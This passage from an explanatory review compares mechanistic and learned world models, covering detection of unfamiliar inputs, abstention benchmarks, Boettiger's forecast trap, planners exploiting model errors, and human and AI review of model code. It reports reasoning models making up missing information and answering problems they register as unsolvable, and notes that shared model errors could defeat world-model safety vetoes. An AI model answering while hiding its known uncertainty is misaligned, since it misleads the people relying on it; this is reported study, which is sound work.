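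Ding and colleagues tested the module on interventions. They took a simulated scene, changed something in it, such as the position of one of three bodies moving under gravity, and had the simulator calculate what would follow. The world model then had to pick the correct next image from a set of candidates. They added the module to eight base models in four simulated worlds. Averaging their results over the eight models gives:

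| World | Correct without the module | Correct with it | Base models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 of 8 |
| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 of 8 |
| Flat shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 of 8 |
| 3D cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 of 8 |

Of the 32 pairings, 21 improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same. Ding and colleagues highlight an average gain of 102.5% in the gravity world, but most of that comes from two base models whose scores roughly quadrupled. The median gain there was about 41%. The module also sometimes made ordinary prediction worse. In the chemistry world, one base model's one-step prediction accuracy fell from 99.5% to 16.0%.

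Causal structure may also explain only a small part of the gain. In a further test in the gravity world, one base model scored 11.5% on interventions and the full method scored 31.0%. With the causal module removed but the rest of the new training kept, the score was still 27.7%, so more than four fifths of the improvement came from something other than the module. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the main results give the same base model only 15.0% with the module. Stańczak and Niazi propose controls for cell models to prevent this kind of confusion.

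### How open were the test worlds?

In each of the simulated tests, researchers did part of the work of finding the causes:

| System | What researchers supplied | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| OneLife | A complete, readable description of the game, with no hidden variables | Scripted situations in the same game |
| ExoPredicator | Object types, basic facts to track, and skills such as picking and placing | More objects and harder goals |
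| CausalVAE module | The simulator's true variables, during training | Scenes altered by an intervention |

Choosing the variables is often the hardest part. Nastl and Hardt had no complete list of what determines a person's income, and causal structure brought no benefit in their data. Their results may also differ from those in the simulated worlds because of the methods, since removing inputs from a predictor is a crude way to use causal knowledge. But nobody has shown that the more elaborate methods keep their advantage when important variables are missing.

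Most of the simulated tests also kept the rules fixed. A robot that has learned how one domino topples the next can handle a longer row because each domino still behaves the same way. This is an advantage over a system that has only memorised short rows, and it helps with a common kind of novelty, in which familiar parts occur in new combinations. But such tests don't show whether the robot would cope if the dominoes themselves changed.

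A language model could probably write sensible rules for a forest, since ecologists have published a great deal about frost, drought and beetles. Checking the rules would be harder. OneLife proposes a rule only after observing a change, and it adjusts a rule's weight only when the rule's condition has held. If the records stop at 14 degrees, it would never propose a rule about damage above 15. A modeller could prompt the language model to add one anyway, but the rule could not be tested against the records, so the forecast for a hotter climate would depend on what the language model had learned about heat from its training text.

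## Can errors be caught before they do harm?

Researchers can often detect unfamiliar inputs, but they can't tell from the inputs alone when familiar conditions have begun to produce different outcomes. Even a model whose forecasts keep coming true can lead to bad decisions, and a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to choose actions that its model mistakenly rates too highly. These problems affect both mechanistic and learned models.

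### Measuring how unfamiliar a place is

Ecologists' simplest check is MESS (multivariate environmental similarity surface), which *The art of modelling range-shifting species* (Elith, Kearney and Phillips, 2010) introduced while modelling the spread of the cane toad across Australia. MESS compares each input separately with its range in the training data, so it misses new combinations of familiar values, such as a hot, wet valley when the training sites were hot or wet but never both.

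To detect such combinations, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, proposed the Nt2 index. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a place is from the average record while allowing for how the inputs usually vary together. With two inputs, the squared distance is

D² = (t² + w² − 2ρtw) / (1 − ρ²)

where t and w are the temperature and rainfall, in standard deviations above or below average, and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing D² by the largest D² among the records gives the index. A value above 1 means that the combination is more unusual than any in the records.

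Suppose both inputs run from −2 to 2 in the records, their correlation is −0.9, and the largest D² is 9:

| Place | Temperature | Rainfall | MESS | D² | Nt2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, dry coast | 1.5 | −1.5 | No warning | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Hot, wet valley | 1.5 | 1.5 | No warning | 45 | 5 |

New combinations of inputs can be common, even where each input is within its reference range. For the Australian shrub *Acacia cyclops*, Mesgaran and colleagues found 10,785 such points worldwide, of which 6,617 had unusual combinations. Climate change can create more, for example when uneven warming breaks the usual link between winter and annual temperatures (Estrada-Peña, 2026, *Days of Future Passed*).

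The Nt2 index measures distance from a single centre, so it can miss a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose half of the records come from mountains at t = −1 and w = 1, and half from coasts at t = 1 and w = −1. A mild place at t = 0 and w = 0 matches the average of both inputs, so its index is 0, even though no record comes from anywhere like it.

*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) instead divides a place's distance from its nearest record by the average distance between records to get a dissimilarity index. The mild place is about 1.4 from its nearest record, and the records are also about 1.4 apart on average, so its index is about 1. Records within each group have an index near 0. Meyer and Pebesma call the places with a low enough index the model's area of applicability.

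In one simulation, a random forest trained on 50 sites in Europe predicted an outcome between 0 and 1 with a root mean square error of 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside. Disagreement among the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of the true errors. Beyond the range of the training data, each tree's prediction stays constant, so disagreement among the trees does not grow with distance from the data.

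The simulated outcome depended clearly on climate, and Meyer and Pebesma expect dissimilarity to track error less closely when the inputs explain less of the outcome. The cut-off is also a matter of judgement. They first set it at the level below which 95% of training records fall, while *waywiser* (2023) describes a later rule based on the spread of the records' own dissimilarity values. A single odd record can also make a place seem similar to the training data, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of similar training records.

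The dissimilarity index gives more weight to inputs that matter more in the fitted model, so it can be low even when the model makes a serious error. The correlative tree model y = 20 − T ignores water, so the index does too. At the wetter site with T = 12, the index would be 0 because the records include sites at 12 degrees, yet the model predicts growth of 8 where the tree grows 16.

### Unfamiliar images

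Developers of neural networks face the same task with photographs, which have no short list of named inputs. One type of detector measures how far a network's internal activity is from its activity on the training images, often with the Mahalanobis distance. Another treats a low confidence score for the network's answer as a warning.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a network's features nor its confidence can reliably identify unfamiliar inputs, because a network learns only the features that help with its own task. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A Mahalanobis detector, which uses the network's features, had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to tell cats from dogs. Confidence is no better as a guide,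 since a network may have low confidence on an ambiguous picture of a cat and high confidence that a dog is a cat. Larger networks and ensembles do not remove the problem.

Results from 2026 are also poor for subtle changes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.54 to 0.59 for most detectors on images close to the training data, and 0.85 to 0.87 for the best detectors on stronger changes. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), six standard detectors averaged AUCs of 0.63 to 0.72, also on corrupted images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best of the six accepted 77% of unfamiliar ones. But these figures don't show how many errors would go undetected, because missing a slight change does no harm if the network still labels the image correctly.

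### Unanswerable questions

A language model can also give a warning by declining to answer. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, a reliable model will ask for the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions of this kind, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%, and the reasoning models often made up the missing information.

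The models may have had the information they needed to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable and still answer it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a 0.1 increase in GPT-4o's confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

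Those models are now old, and some newer ones rarely guess. In autumn 2026, on Artificial Analysis' factual knowledge test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly and mostly abstained on the rest. The published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and about 22% wrongly. Claude knew more, but a user who can't check the answers might be safer with Gemini.

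A model can abstain often without weighing the risk of being wrong. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a scoring rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being correct exceeds t. Telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

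Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. A program estimated the chance that each answer was correct, adjusted the estimate using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the estimate exceeded t, so raising the threshold never produced more answers. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, the program scored worse than the simple instruction at t = 0.75. A warning system tuned on familiar data also has to extrapolate when it is used on unfamiliar data.

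### When the inputs look normal

None of these methods can detect a changed mechanism if the inputs look the same as before. Each calculates its warning from the new input, the fitted model and the old data, so the same input always produces the same warning, even if it now leads to a different outcome.

Suppose trees start to grow only 1.5 units per unit of water instead of 2. At a site with T = 12 and W = 4, the causal model predicts 8, but true growth is 6. The records include many similar sites, so MESS, the Nt2 index and the dissimilarity index would all classify this one as familiar. A neural network's confidence would not change either. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that anyone who applies a model to a new place assumes the relationships it learned still hold there.

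One solution is to measure whatever changed the mechanism and add it as an input, but someone must first suspect it. The other is to compare forecasts with outcomes. Estrada-Peña did this for four tick species, fitting models to each decade's records and checking them against later decades. Models that fitted their own decade very well often predicted later ones poorly. The main cause appeared to be records that covered too little of the climate the ticks live in, rather than a changed mechanism, but no one could have detected the problem from the earlier fit. Such checks also take time, from days for a weather forecast to what may be decades for a forecast of tree growth.

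### A missing answer or a wrong one

When a model returns no answer, users can at least see that it has failed. The cherry model sometimes gave no bloom date in warm cities, and a grower could then have turned to another forecast. FourCastNet underestimated severe storms with no such sign that its forecasts were wrong.

Mechanistic models that fail don't generally return a blank, which would be easier to notice than a wrong answer. The cherry model also gave wrong dates, and the growth equation without a heat term returns 16 at 18 degrees with no more warning than at 12. To get a blank, a modeller has to add a rule, such as one that withholds forecasts outside the area of applicability.

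Whether abstaining is better than predicting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In Moon's scoring rule, a correct answer gains 1 − t compared with abstaining, and a wrong one loses t. A wrong answer therefore loses three times what a correct one gains when t = 0.75, and nine times as much when t = 0.9. Abstaining is also less useful to someone who has to act anyway. A forester with a bare hillside must plant something or leave it to regenerate naturally, and both choices depend on some forecast.

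### Is it worse to predict too much or too little?

A map of a species' range can include places where the species can't live or omit places where it can. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a place is suitable. Marking the place as suitable is the better choice if

p > F / (F + M)

For an invasive plant, a miss may let it spread permanently, while a false alarm keeps a harmless plant out of gardens. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, officials should treat every place with a probability above 0.1 as suitable.

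For an endangered species, the worse error depends on the decision. Conservationists who release rare animals in an unsuitable valley may lose animals they can't replace, so they might require a 0.9 probability that a valley is suitable. But when they are choosing land to protect, omitting a suitable valley could let developers clear some of the last habitat, so a low threshold makes more sense. In an assessment of extinction risk, overestimating the range makes the species look safer than it is.

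A single forecast can therefore produce several maps, depending on the threshold for calling a place suitable. Higgins and colleagues used a threshold that gave equal weight to presences and absences. Officials screening for invaders would want a lower one, especially with MaxEnt, which marked too little land abroad as suitable for every species. But a lower threshold would also add many false alarms, because it would not make MaxEnt better at distinguishing suitable places from unsuitable ones. The choice of model still matters a great deal, because MaxEnt and the plant-growth model typically disagreed over about 10,000 grid cells worldwide, an area that could be nearly as large as Australia.

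### Good forecasts, bad decisions

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can expose a bad model only if the model forecasts badly. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses simulated fisheries, where the true system is known, to show that choosing the model that forecasts more accurately can lead to worse decisions.

In one example, a manager wants to catch striped bass and river herring while conserving cormorants. The bass and cormorants both eat herring. The true system has three competing species of herring, but the manager can't count any of them and uses a simpler model that treats them as one. The manager must choose fixed levels of fishing for bass and herring.

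Model A gets the feeding relationships right but estimates herring growth less accurately. Model B leaves out the true feeding link between bass and herring and oversimplifies the one between cormorants and herring. Boettiger scored the results with half of the weight on the cormorants and a quarter on each catch:

| | Forecasts of bass and cormorants | Value achieved, compared with the best possible |
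|---|---|---|
| Model A | Accurate far into the future | 38% |
| Model B | Too high for bass, too low for cormorants | Nearly 100% |

Under model A the populations decline steadily, as the model predicts, so the manager has no reason to doubt it. Both models are process-based, and the one with the more realistic structure leads to the worse result.

Boettiger's second example, with a single species, explains how this can happen. If future catches count as much as present ones, the best policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the surplus. The manager needs to know that size, and a model can get it right while getting almost everything else wrong. Some invented numbers, in thousands of tonnes, show the effect:

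| | Stock size the model recommends | Yearly growth it predicts there | True growth there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 8 | 8.4 |

Model 1 underestimates growth by half but leads to the largest possible catch, 10. Model 2 is nearly right every year but leads to a catch of 8.4 from a much smaller stock. A manager who relies on Model 2 never sees what a stock of 50 would produce.

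Learning from new data can lead to worse decisions. Boettiger simulated a fishery manager who began 99% sure of the model that led to better decisions, then updated that belief by comparing forecasts with observations. After one update, the manager had switched almost entirely to the model with better forecasts. This reduced the value of the fishery by 58%, compared with using the first model throughout. With 42 candidate models, the loss was 32%.

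These simulations show that the trap exists, but not how common it is. Boettiger expects it to be more likely in complex systems that people can only partly observe and where they have few possible actions, as in much of forestry and fishing. The trap arises only when all the available models are imperfect, because the true model would forecast at least as well as any other and also lead to the best decisions.

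A manager can escape this trap by considering a wider range of models, choosing a policy that works acceptably under all of them, or trying an action that none of them recommends. Letting the stock grow to 50 would expose model 2's error. The trap also limits what ecological tests can show. The pollen, acacia and flounder studies scored forecasts rather than decisions, so their results give good reason to expect that process-based models lead to better decisions, but they do not demonstrate it.

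### How a planner finds its model's mistakes

Boettiger's manager compared a few models. A planner that searches through many possible actions faces a further problem, model exploitation, which works as follows:

1. The world model predicts a value for each action. Each prediction equals the action's true value plus an error, which may be positive or negative.
2. The planner picks the action with the highest prediction.
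3. An action can rank highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, so overrated actions are more common at the top of the list than elsewhere.
4. The more actions the planner considers, the larger the overestimate it is likely to find.

Suppose every action is really worth 10 and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of ten actions will appear to be worth about 11.5, and the best of 1,000 about 13.2. The chosen action will usually turn out to be worth less than estimated, but the planner loses nothing by choosing it, because every action is worth 10.

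The harm comes when the model is less accurate about some actions than others. Suppose familiar actions are worth 10, with a standard error of 0.5, and unfamiliar ones are worth only 6, with a standard error of 3. A planner can allow for this by subtracting a penalty from each prediction, here twice the standard error. The highest predictions are then, on average:

| Actions of each kind | Familiar, no penalty | Unfamiliar, no penalty | Familiar, with penalty | Unfamiliar, with penalty |
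|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 11.9 | 17.6 | 10.9 | 11.6 |

Without the penalty, the planner chooses an unfamiliar action and gets 6 instead of 10. The penalty prevents this with 100 actions of each kind, but not with 10,000. A more powerful planner therefore needs a larger penalty or a more accurate model.

The argument applies to equations as well as networks. Suppose a forester's planner uses y = 2W to choose between a cool site with 6 units of water and a hot site, at 18 degrees, with 8. It predicts growth of 12 and 16 and picks the hot site, where heat damage reduces true growth to 7. A search over thousands of sites would keep favouring hot, wet ones because the equation ignores heat. A simple equation tends to be wrong across a whole region, while a flexible network may also overrate isolated actions that only a wide search would find.

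In practice, the planner has to estimate the size of the errors, which it can do by running several models and measuring how much they disagree. Elith and colleagues found that cane toad models that performed similarly in the current climate made widely different predictions for a new one. A planner could use such disagreement as a warning. Averaging five models with independent errors also reduces the standard error for unfamiliar actions from 3 to about 1.3. The best of 100 unfamiliar actions then appears to be worth 9.4, less than the 10.6 of the best familiar one.

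Neither method works if the models share an error. Five growth equations without a heat term would all predict 16 for the hot site, so there would be no disagreement to penalise. Elith and colleagues warn that models can all agree and still be wrong, for example because the species has not yet spread to every place that suits it. A planner can instead penalise distance from the data, which would count against a site at 18 degrees when the records stop at 14. Shared errors are also a concern for AI safety plans that use a world model to veto dangerous actions.

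Penalties for uncertainty steer the planner away from unfamiliar actions, even good ones. They also conflict with one of Boettiger's ways out of the forecast trap, which is to try something the planner wouldn't choose under any model. A forester can partly reconcile the two by planting an unfamiliar species on a few small plots, where a failure would do little harm and the results would show which model was right. The plots can't reproduce the climate of 2090, but some could be on the hottest and driest ground available.

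## Does explicit structure make a system easier for people to check?

Explicit structure helps people check a model if they know the subject and have time to study it, but showing users how a model works has not reliably helped them catch its mistakes. The advantage also shrinks as models grow, and AI now writes code faster than people can review it.

Checking a model involves at least four tasks. The growth equation y = 2W, which leaves out heat damage above 15 degrees, shows how each might go, compared with a random forest fitted to the same records:

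| Task | With the equation | With the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Understand a prediction | See that 8 units of water give growth of 16 | Follow hundreds of decision trees, or accept a summary |
| Find a wrong assumption | Notice that temperature is missing | Try invented sites and look for implausible answers |
| Foresee where the model will fail | Expect errors at hot sites | Measure how far a site is from the data |
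| Correct it without breaking the rest | Add a heat term that is zero below 15 degrees | Refit with records from hot sites, which may change other predictions too |

The equation does better in every row, but this check is easier than most real ones because the equation has only one input and one parameter, and the reader already knows that heat harms trees.

### Rudin's case for readable models

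*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build readable models from the start, instead of the usual practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which.

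An explanation of a model may use different inputs from the model itself, even if it reproduces every output. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped explain them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simple model doesn't show what COMPAS computes.

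If COMPAS were a readable model, a judge could see directly that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A shorter model would also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does.

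Her best evidence that readability exposes wrong assumptions comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models helped the team correct problems in the data and discover false assumptions about how the data arose, which improved predictions significantly. This is one team's experience, without a comparison group that worked from opaque models.

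Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate applies mainly to tables of meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests. The success of neural networks in weather forecasting suggests that the claim doesn't hold for every kind of data. A readable model also isn't necessarily causal.

### Publishing a model's assumptions

Ecologists have a standard format for publishing the assumptions of their simulation models, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details). In their update of the protocol, Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, set out seven parts, always in the same order:

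1. the model's purpose, and the real-world patterns by which to judge it
2. the things it represents, their variables, and the scales of time and space
3. the processes, and the order in which they run
4. the design concepts
5. the starting conditions
6. the input data
7. the details of each process

Under the design concepts, modellers state which processes they impose and which emerge from the behaviour of individuals. Radchuk and her co-authors consider this distinction central to transferability. The update also encourages modellers to justify each choice, for instance by giving the source of every parameter value. One way to justify an equation is to run it separately under all the conditions that can occur in the full model. An ecologist who ran y = 2W at 18 degrees, for example, might notice the missing heat damage.

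A forester's adviser who distrusts a drought equation can look it up in the model's written description, see where it came from and challenge it without disputing the whole model. But the description may not match the program. Grimm and colleagues find that modellers tend to write down their mental picture of a model, and they suggest the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". They add that many modellers trust only the code. Their protocol for describing models is widely used in ecology, but that doesn't show that it helps readers find more errors.

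### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression. In the first three experiments, some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. The two models made the same predictions for nearly every flat, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

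The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers measured how far people moved away from that price:

| Experiment | People | Design | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller corrections |
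| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-input model only; half of the people got a warning about unusual flats | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so readability helped them understand it. But they were no more likely to follow the model when it was right. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than people who had one.

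Anchoring may explain part of the effect. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could read the formula guessed a high price and may have stayed close to it. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained when the researchers dropped that step in the fourth experiment. The researchers suspect the coefficients distracted people from the flat's odd layout, which would explain why a warning removed the difference.

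One bedroom with three bathrooms is a new combination of familiar values, like the hot, wet valley. A check such as the Nt2 index could give the warning automatically. It uses only the model's inputs, so it works equally well for an opaque model.

Recent experiments do not overturn these results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a 2025 experiment on bicycle rentals, people who saw the model's workings had a mean error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for those who didn't. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Average error is also a poor guide to whether people caught the largest mistakes.

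*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with 42 people that tested error-finding more directly. The researchers deliberately trained a readable model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so it made mistakes such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Participants studied graphs of each input's effect and practised on 16 cases with feedback. Their average error on new cases was then 99, compared with 121 for the model. When asked which of six ranges of an input contained a large model error, they chose correctly about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

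The pilot's participants found only a third of the model's weaknesses. The pilot had no comparison group with an opaque model, so the graphs may have helped less than the feedback or common sense about cycling in the wind did.

Readability may help a model's developers more than its users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading flats by reading the coefficients and noticing the high value of a bathroom. They foresaw where the model would fail because they were looking for a failure and had time to think about it. Most of their participants were trying to price a flat. A forester choosing seedlings from a web app is in much the same position, so it matters more that specialists have studied the model before the app's release than that the forester can read it.

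### Too large to understand

Rudin cites a common estimate that people can keep seven things in mind, give or take two. Two inputs fit within that limit, but CASTANEA's 80 or so parameters do not. Any two of those parameters might interact, which makes about 3,160 possible pairs. Different parameter values can also produce similar outputs (equifinality), which makes it harder still to tell which values are right.

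More complex models need longer documentation. Grimm and colleagues say a typical ODD description is 5 to 10 pages long, but one for a complex model can exceed 30 or 40. Authors often move long descriptions to a supplement, where reviewers may read them less carefully. The update recommends describing each large component separately, so that readers can check them one at a time. This helps readers find errors within a component more than errors in how components interact.

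AI-written world models can be even larger. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and keeps its model of each game as a Python codebase. The system repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with simpler general rules, provided the code still passes its checks. This should make the code easier to read, though a short program can still be wrong.

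Automatic checks can show that such a program runs, but not that it describes the right world. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn written descriptions of nine games into explicit world models, three times each. Of the 135 world models, 134 passed checks such as whether the probabilities sum to one, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own version.

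People can reasonably formalise the same situation in different ways, so a mismatch is not always an error, but some clearly were. For a game with two levels of bid, Claude Opus 5 added extra levels that the description ruled out, and produced a model with 101 states. A person could find the extra levels only by comparing the code with the description.

### Who finds the faults in AI-written code?

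People appear to be giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research and development projects on GitHub. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. About 80% of the other changes still had a human reviewer, and the share for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Fewer comments could also mean the code had fewer problems, so this is only indirect evidence of reduced attention.

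AI reviewers can do some of the checking. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and further checks. The reviewers could read the project and run its code. The best of nine combinations of model and effort level accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the worst accepted 78%. Across all nine, the reviewers rejected only about 9% of the correct changes.

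These were hard cases, since ordinary testing had already missed the faults. The labels are also debatable, because for 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the stricter test may require something that the original request did not. A reviewer who accepted one of those changes may have been right.

Some faults can't be detected by reading the code alone. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short functions and asked AI models to find them. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. But when a function used the wrong method for estimating interest rates between two known values, Claude missed the error in all five attempts and raised an unrelated concern. In another test, the code swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude described the swapped values as correct. Gemini caught that bug every time, but all four models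 tested missed an incorrect rule about medical diagnosis codes.

These tests were small, and newer models may know more of the conventions, but the difficulty remains for facts that nobody has published. The code of a forest model looks equally sensible whether heat damage starts at 15 or 17 degrees, and a reviewer needs measurements of trees to tell which is right.

AI reviewers may also check material that people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a problem that, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. The AI reviewer could have learned much less from reading an opaque model's weights.

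### Noticing a missing rule

A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one, because there is no faulty line to find. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied code world models of a board game that lacked a tiebreak rule. The rule decided only 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of those between competent players. A model without it could pass a test on random games with 100% accuracy. A planner using such a model scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

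If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N test games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N

If r is 0.025, a sample of 20 games will miss the rule 60% of the time, and a sample of 100 will miss it 8% of the time. If r is 0.001, even a sample of 1,000 games will miss it 37% of the time.

Showing the language model more example games did not lead it to infer the missing rule, but supplying the complete rules worked better. Because the code is readable, a person could also find the omission by checking the code for each rule in the rulebook. Forests have no such complete list of rules, so an ecologist has to think of heat damage before noticing that it is missing.

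Testers can also check a model in the situations a planner seeks out. In a second game, Aguilar Martín planted an error in how the model inferred hidden information, and 2,000 random games failed to reveal it. Replacing one of those games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the error. Testers can do this without reading the model, but they need the true game for comparison, and a forester making predictions for 2090 has no equivalent.

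### Correcting one part without breaking the rest

People should be able to repair a model piece by piece if its rules are separate. According to Khan and colleagues, the aim of coded world models is to be "interpretable, editable, and verifiable by humans". In OneLife, a person can rewrite the rule for zombies without changing the rule for stone.

Calibration can undo this advantage. Suppose a forest model multiplies growth by the share of trees that survive. True growth is 10 and true survival is 0.8, so the forest gains 8. The model's growth equation wrongly gives 16, but calibration has set survival to 0.5, so the model also predicts 8. If an ecologist corrects growth to 10, the prediction falls to 5. The correction is right, but it makes the forecast worse because the growth error no longer cancels the survival error. Someone who judged the correction by the forecast alone might reverse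 it.

Ku, Law and colleagues (2026), in *World Editing*, measured how well AI agents alter explicit worlds. They gave agents 110 requests to change the code of two video games, Minecraft and Terraria, and counted a success only if the altered game met every requirement:

| Type of change | Example | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property | Increase a weapon's damage | 96.3% | 92.6% |
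| A new object or character | Add a monster | 86.2% | 72.4% |
| A rule of behaviour | Add a dash through the air | 81.5% | 66.7% |
| Several connected systems | Overhaul the economy | 48.1% | 55.6% |

Larger changes had more requirements, but the decline persisted among tasks with similar numbers of requirements. Most failed edits still loaded and ran, so the person who requested the change might not notice the fault. The benchmark is weaker evidence about side effects, because only 30 of the 110 tasks tested whether unrelated parts of the game stayed the same, and those 30 were mostly the simplest tasks. Changing a number in a forest model is like the changes in the first row of the table, while adding beetles that respond to heat and attack drought-stressed trees is closer to those in the last row.

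### Reading a neural network from the inside

People can also try to check an opaque network by studying its internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Sparse autoencoders split that activity into features that people may recognise, such as a particular topic. Activation patching tests whether a piece of activity affects the output by copying it from one run of the network into another.

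These methods can recover useful information. Liu and colleagues read gravitational forces from inside one of their orbit networks almost perfectly, although they knew which law to look for. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) suggests that activation patching may reveal when a clinical model relies too heavily on patients' demographic details. It also describes using internal signals to decide when to pass a question to another method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) expresses the hope that auditors will find rare but serious errors that behavioural tests miss.

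People can find information inside a network without being able to use it to repair the network. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that mechanistic methods failed to correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect. If this result generalizes, interpretability is currently better for finding faults than for fixing them.

Showing internal information to ordinary users has had mixed results, as with the flat prices. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designing chatbots for emotional support misjudged how strongly their bots would express 11 of 15 traits. A display based on the network's internal activity increased their trust but did not have the effect on their designs that the researchers had expected.

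A compromise is to build readable steps into a network. A concept bottleneck model first estimates things that people can name and then bases its prediction on them. For a forest, it might estimate frost damage and drought stress before predicting survival, and a forester who knew that the frost estimate was too high could correct it. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay participants made more changes to a model's concept estimates when the model was inaccurate, and also reversed more of those changes. This suggests that they noticed something was wrong, but not that they always knew how to fix it.

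A short equation's advantage over a network is greatest when a reader needs to check what the model leaves out. Anyone can see that y = 2W has no heat term. An auditor who finds no response to heat in a network can't conclude that there is none, because the network may encode the response in a form that the auditor's method doesn't detect. A program of several thousand lines falls between the two. A reader can search all of it for temperature, but the effect of heat may depend on dozens of functions that each look harmless.

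## What do AI safety plans built on explicit world models assume?

AI safety plans built on explicit world models assume that the model covers every important cause of harm and that those causes will keep working as they did in the past. Their designers state these assumptions openly, and some plans include ways to detect when one fails. But nobody has shown that such a model would stay accurate in an open, unfamiliar setting. The best practical results come from software, where people wrote the rules themselves.

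### A proof about a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of plans with three parts:

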